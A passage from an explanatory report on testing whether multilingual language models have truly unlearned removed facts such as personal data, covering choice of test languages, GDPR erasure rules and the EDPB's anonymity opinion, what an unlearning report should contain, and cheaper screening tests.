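A developer can improve these odds by choosing some of the test languages deliberately. The languages in which the model probably learned the facts should come first, since Lu and Koehn found that false stories learned in Hausa came up mostly in Hausa. The test should also include the languages used for unlearning and any in which facts leaked in earlier tests of the same method. A random selection from the remaining languages can then help find unexpected leaks. The developer should make this selection before seeing the results, and it should cover different scripts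 and amounts of training text.

Choosing some of the test languages at random matters because developers tend to pick languages for which they already have good translations and reliable judges, and they probably know least about the model's behaviour in the others. Results for the deliberately chosen languages shouldn't go into an estimate for all languages, because the developer picked them for being unusual.

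### What European law requires

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), lets a person require an organisation that controls their data to erase it "without undue delay" on certain grounds. *Right of deletion*, from Spain's tax agency, Agencia Tributaria, lists these grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data or when the person withdraws consent and there is no other legal basis. *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists exceptions for freedom of expression, legal obligations, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims.

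The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so a home address is still personal data when translated into Hindi. Article 17, which sets out the right to erasure, doesn't mention language, and the natural reading is that erasing only the English version isn't enough. But the article also gives no test for deciding whether a language model still contains the address.

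The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which helps national authorities apply the GDPR consistently, has come closer to such a test. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. Whether a developer has complied with an erasure request is a separate question, and a model that isn't anonymous isn't automatically unlawful. The standard is still useful for unlearning because it concerns whether people can get personal data out of a model.

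A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, are both "insignificant". This must hold for every person whose data was used in training. Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given factors such as cost, time and available technology.

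The opinion's guidance on anonymity and testing doesn't mention the language of queries. Still, asking in another language takes little time or money, so it probably counts as a means that people are reasonably likely to use. No court or regulator has to accept that inference, but a developer who tests only in English would need a good argument against it.

The opinion gives no percentage for "insignificant", so a leak rate below 1% isn't a legal safe harbour. Because the standard covers every individual, an average over people can mislead just as an average over languages can. Suppose a developer removes 20 facts about each of 200 people and 2% of the 4,000 facts leak. Those 80 facts could belong to 80 different people, or they could be all 20 facts about each of four people. A developer should therefore report the number of people affected and the worst result for any one person.

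The EDPB also distinguishes between public models, which unknown people can attack with unknown methods, and internal models that only employees can use. It accepts that authorities may expect different levels of testing for each. It warns that passing tests of well-known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. By the same reasoning, a clean result in 20 languages is evidence only about those languages. The assessment should also consider direct access to the model, so question-based tests may need recovery tests alongside them.

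The opinion mentions unlearning only briefly, as one of several measures that might help a developer justify its use of personal data. It suggests that people could report cases where a model reproduces their data and explain how to trigger them, so that the developer can repeat the test and look into unlearning. Such a report should record the original wording, script and answer language. If someone finds their address by asking in Urdu, a developer who repeats the question in English may wrongly conclude there is no problem.

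The EDPB doesn't endorse any unlearning method or score. Its opinion guides data protection authorities, which decide case by case. If a developer has used personal data unlawfully, their options range from imposing a fine to ordering the deletion of the training data or even the model, if proportionate. They can also consider whether retraining would fix the problem. The law may change, as the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. The law firm Osborne Clarke has marked these amendments in a copy of the text, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

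### What a report should contain

Papers summarise their results differently. Skow and colleagues give the worst-language score next to the mean, *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* relies mainly on two averages, and Lizzo and Heck give a pass or fail for each pair of languages. This makes the papers' main results hard to compare, even where they test the same methods.

For a commercial model, the natural place for such results is the system card, which some developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and risks. The EDPB similarly lists model cards and voluntary annual reports among the ways a developer could give people more information. It would also ideally expect an authority to check records of who tested a model, when, how and how extensively, along with the results.

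A claim that a multilingual model has unlearned something should come with at least the following.

| What to report | Error it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| The aim of the unlearning, and what access outsiders will have | Using a test with typed questions to support a claim about released weights |
| The languages of learning, unlearning, questions and answers | Crediting unlearning with an effect that comes from how the model learned the facts |
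| Scores for each language before and after unlearning, and for a retain-only model | Counting ignorance as forgetting, or lucky guesses as leaks |
| The number of people, facts and questions, with intervals that allow for several questions about one person | Treating 300 questions about 15 people as 300 independent tests |
| How the developer chose the test languages | Presenting a test of convenient languages as evidence about all of them |
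| The mean and the worst-language score, with the worst languages retested on new questions | Hiding a leak in an average, or exaggerating one by picking the unluckiest result |
| The share of facts and people with a leak in at least one language | Missing leaks that involve different facts in different languages |
| Answers scored by meaning, with human checks of the judge and the translations | Counting a right answer in an unexpected language as forgotten, or a judge's mistake as a leak |
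| Neighbour knowledge and general ability in each language | Passing a model because it no longer works |
| A recovery test, if outsiders can fine-tune the model or obtain its weights | Treating hidden information as removed |
| The model version, date, prompts and settings | Applying an old result to a model that has changed |

The retain-only model is the hardest item for a company to provide. As a partial substitute, the developer can ask the model similar questions about people who don't appear in its training data. If the model guesses the right nationality for 8% of them, a score of 8% on the forget set isn't evidence of a leak. The developer can also add some invented people to a smaller model's training data, unlearn them with the same procedure, and compare the result with a retain-only version of that model. Neither substitute is as good as a retain-only version of the original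 model. For example, invented people in a small model may be easier to unlearn than real people in a large one.

Publishing the full test prompts and replies would defeat the purpose of unlearning if the prompts named the people whose data the developer had removed. The public version can give totals for each language, while an independent auditor sees the names, questions and replies. If only one person in a small language community made a removal request, even a count of leaks in that language might help identify them.

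A developer should also set the pass mark before running the test. Otherwise, they could easily choose the user-weighted mean when the worst language looks bad, or drop that language because its translations seem doubtful. If the translations are faulty, the developer should repair them and test again. Until then, the result for that language is "not tested" rather than a pass.

### When a cheaper test is enough

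Generating and scoring 52,200 replies mostly takes computing time. Checking the translations and the judge in 174 languages is much harder to arrange, because it requires people who can read those languages. If a company wants its internal assistant to forget the specifications of a discontinued product, that effort would be out of proportion to the harm. A wrong or leaked answer might waste a few minutes, and the company could correct it.

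A quick screen could use 20 questions in each language, or 3,480 for all 174. This is enough to find large leaks but not small ones.

| True leak rate | Chance of at least one leak in 20 independent questions |
|---|---|
| 60% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 99% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 2% | 33% |

The developer could then run the full test only in languages where the screen finds a leak and in those users are most likely to choose. If a service has users in four languages, the developer might reasonably test those four thoroughly and screen 20 others. The developer should then claim only that the test found no large leaks in the languages it covered. Even a screen should include a few checks of retained facts, to catch a broken model.

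This approach suits cases where a leak would do little harm and the developer can fix it quickly. It is much less suitable for home addresses, medical details and models with downloadable weights, because one successful question may cause harm that nobody can undo. If the company later opens its internal assistant to the public or adds personal files to its training, the risk rises and the quick screen no longer supports the release.
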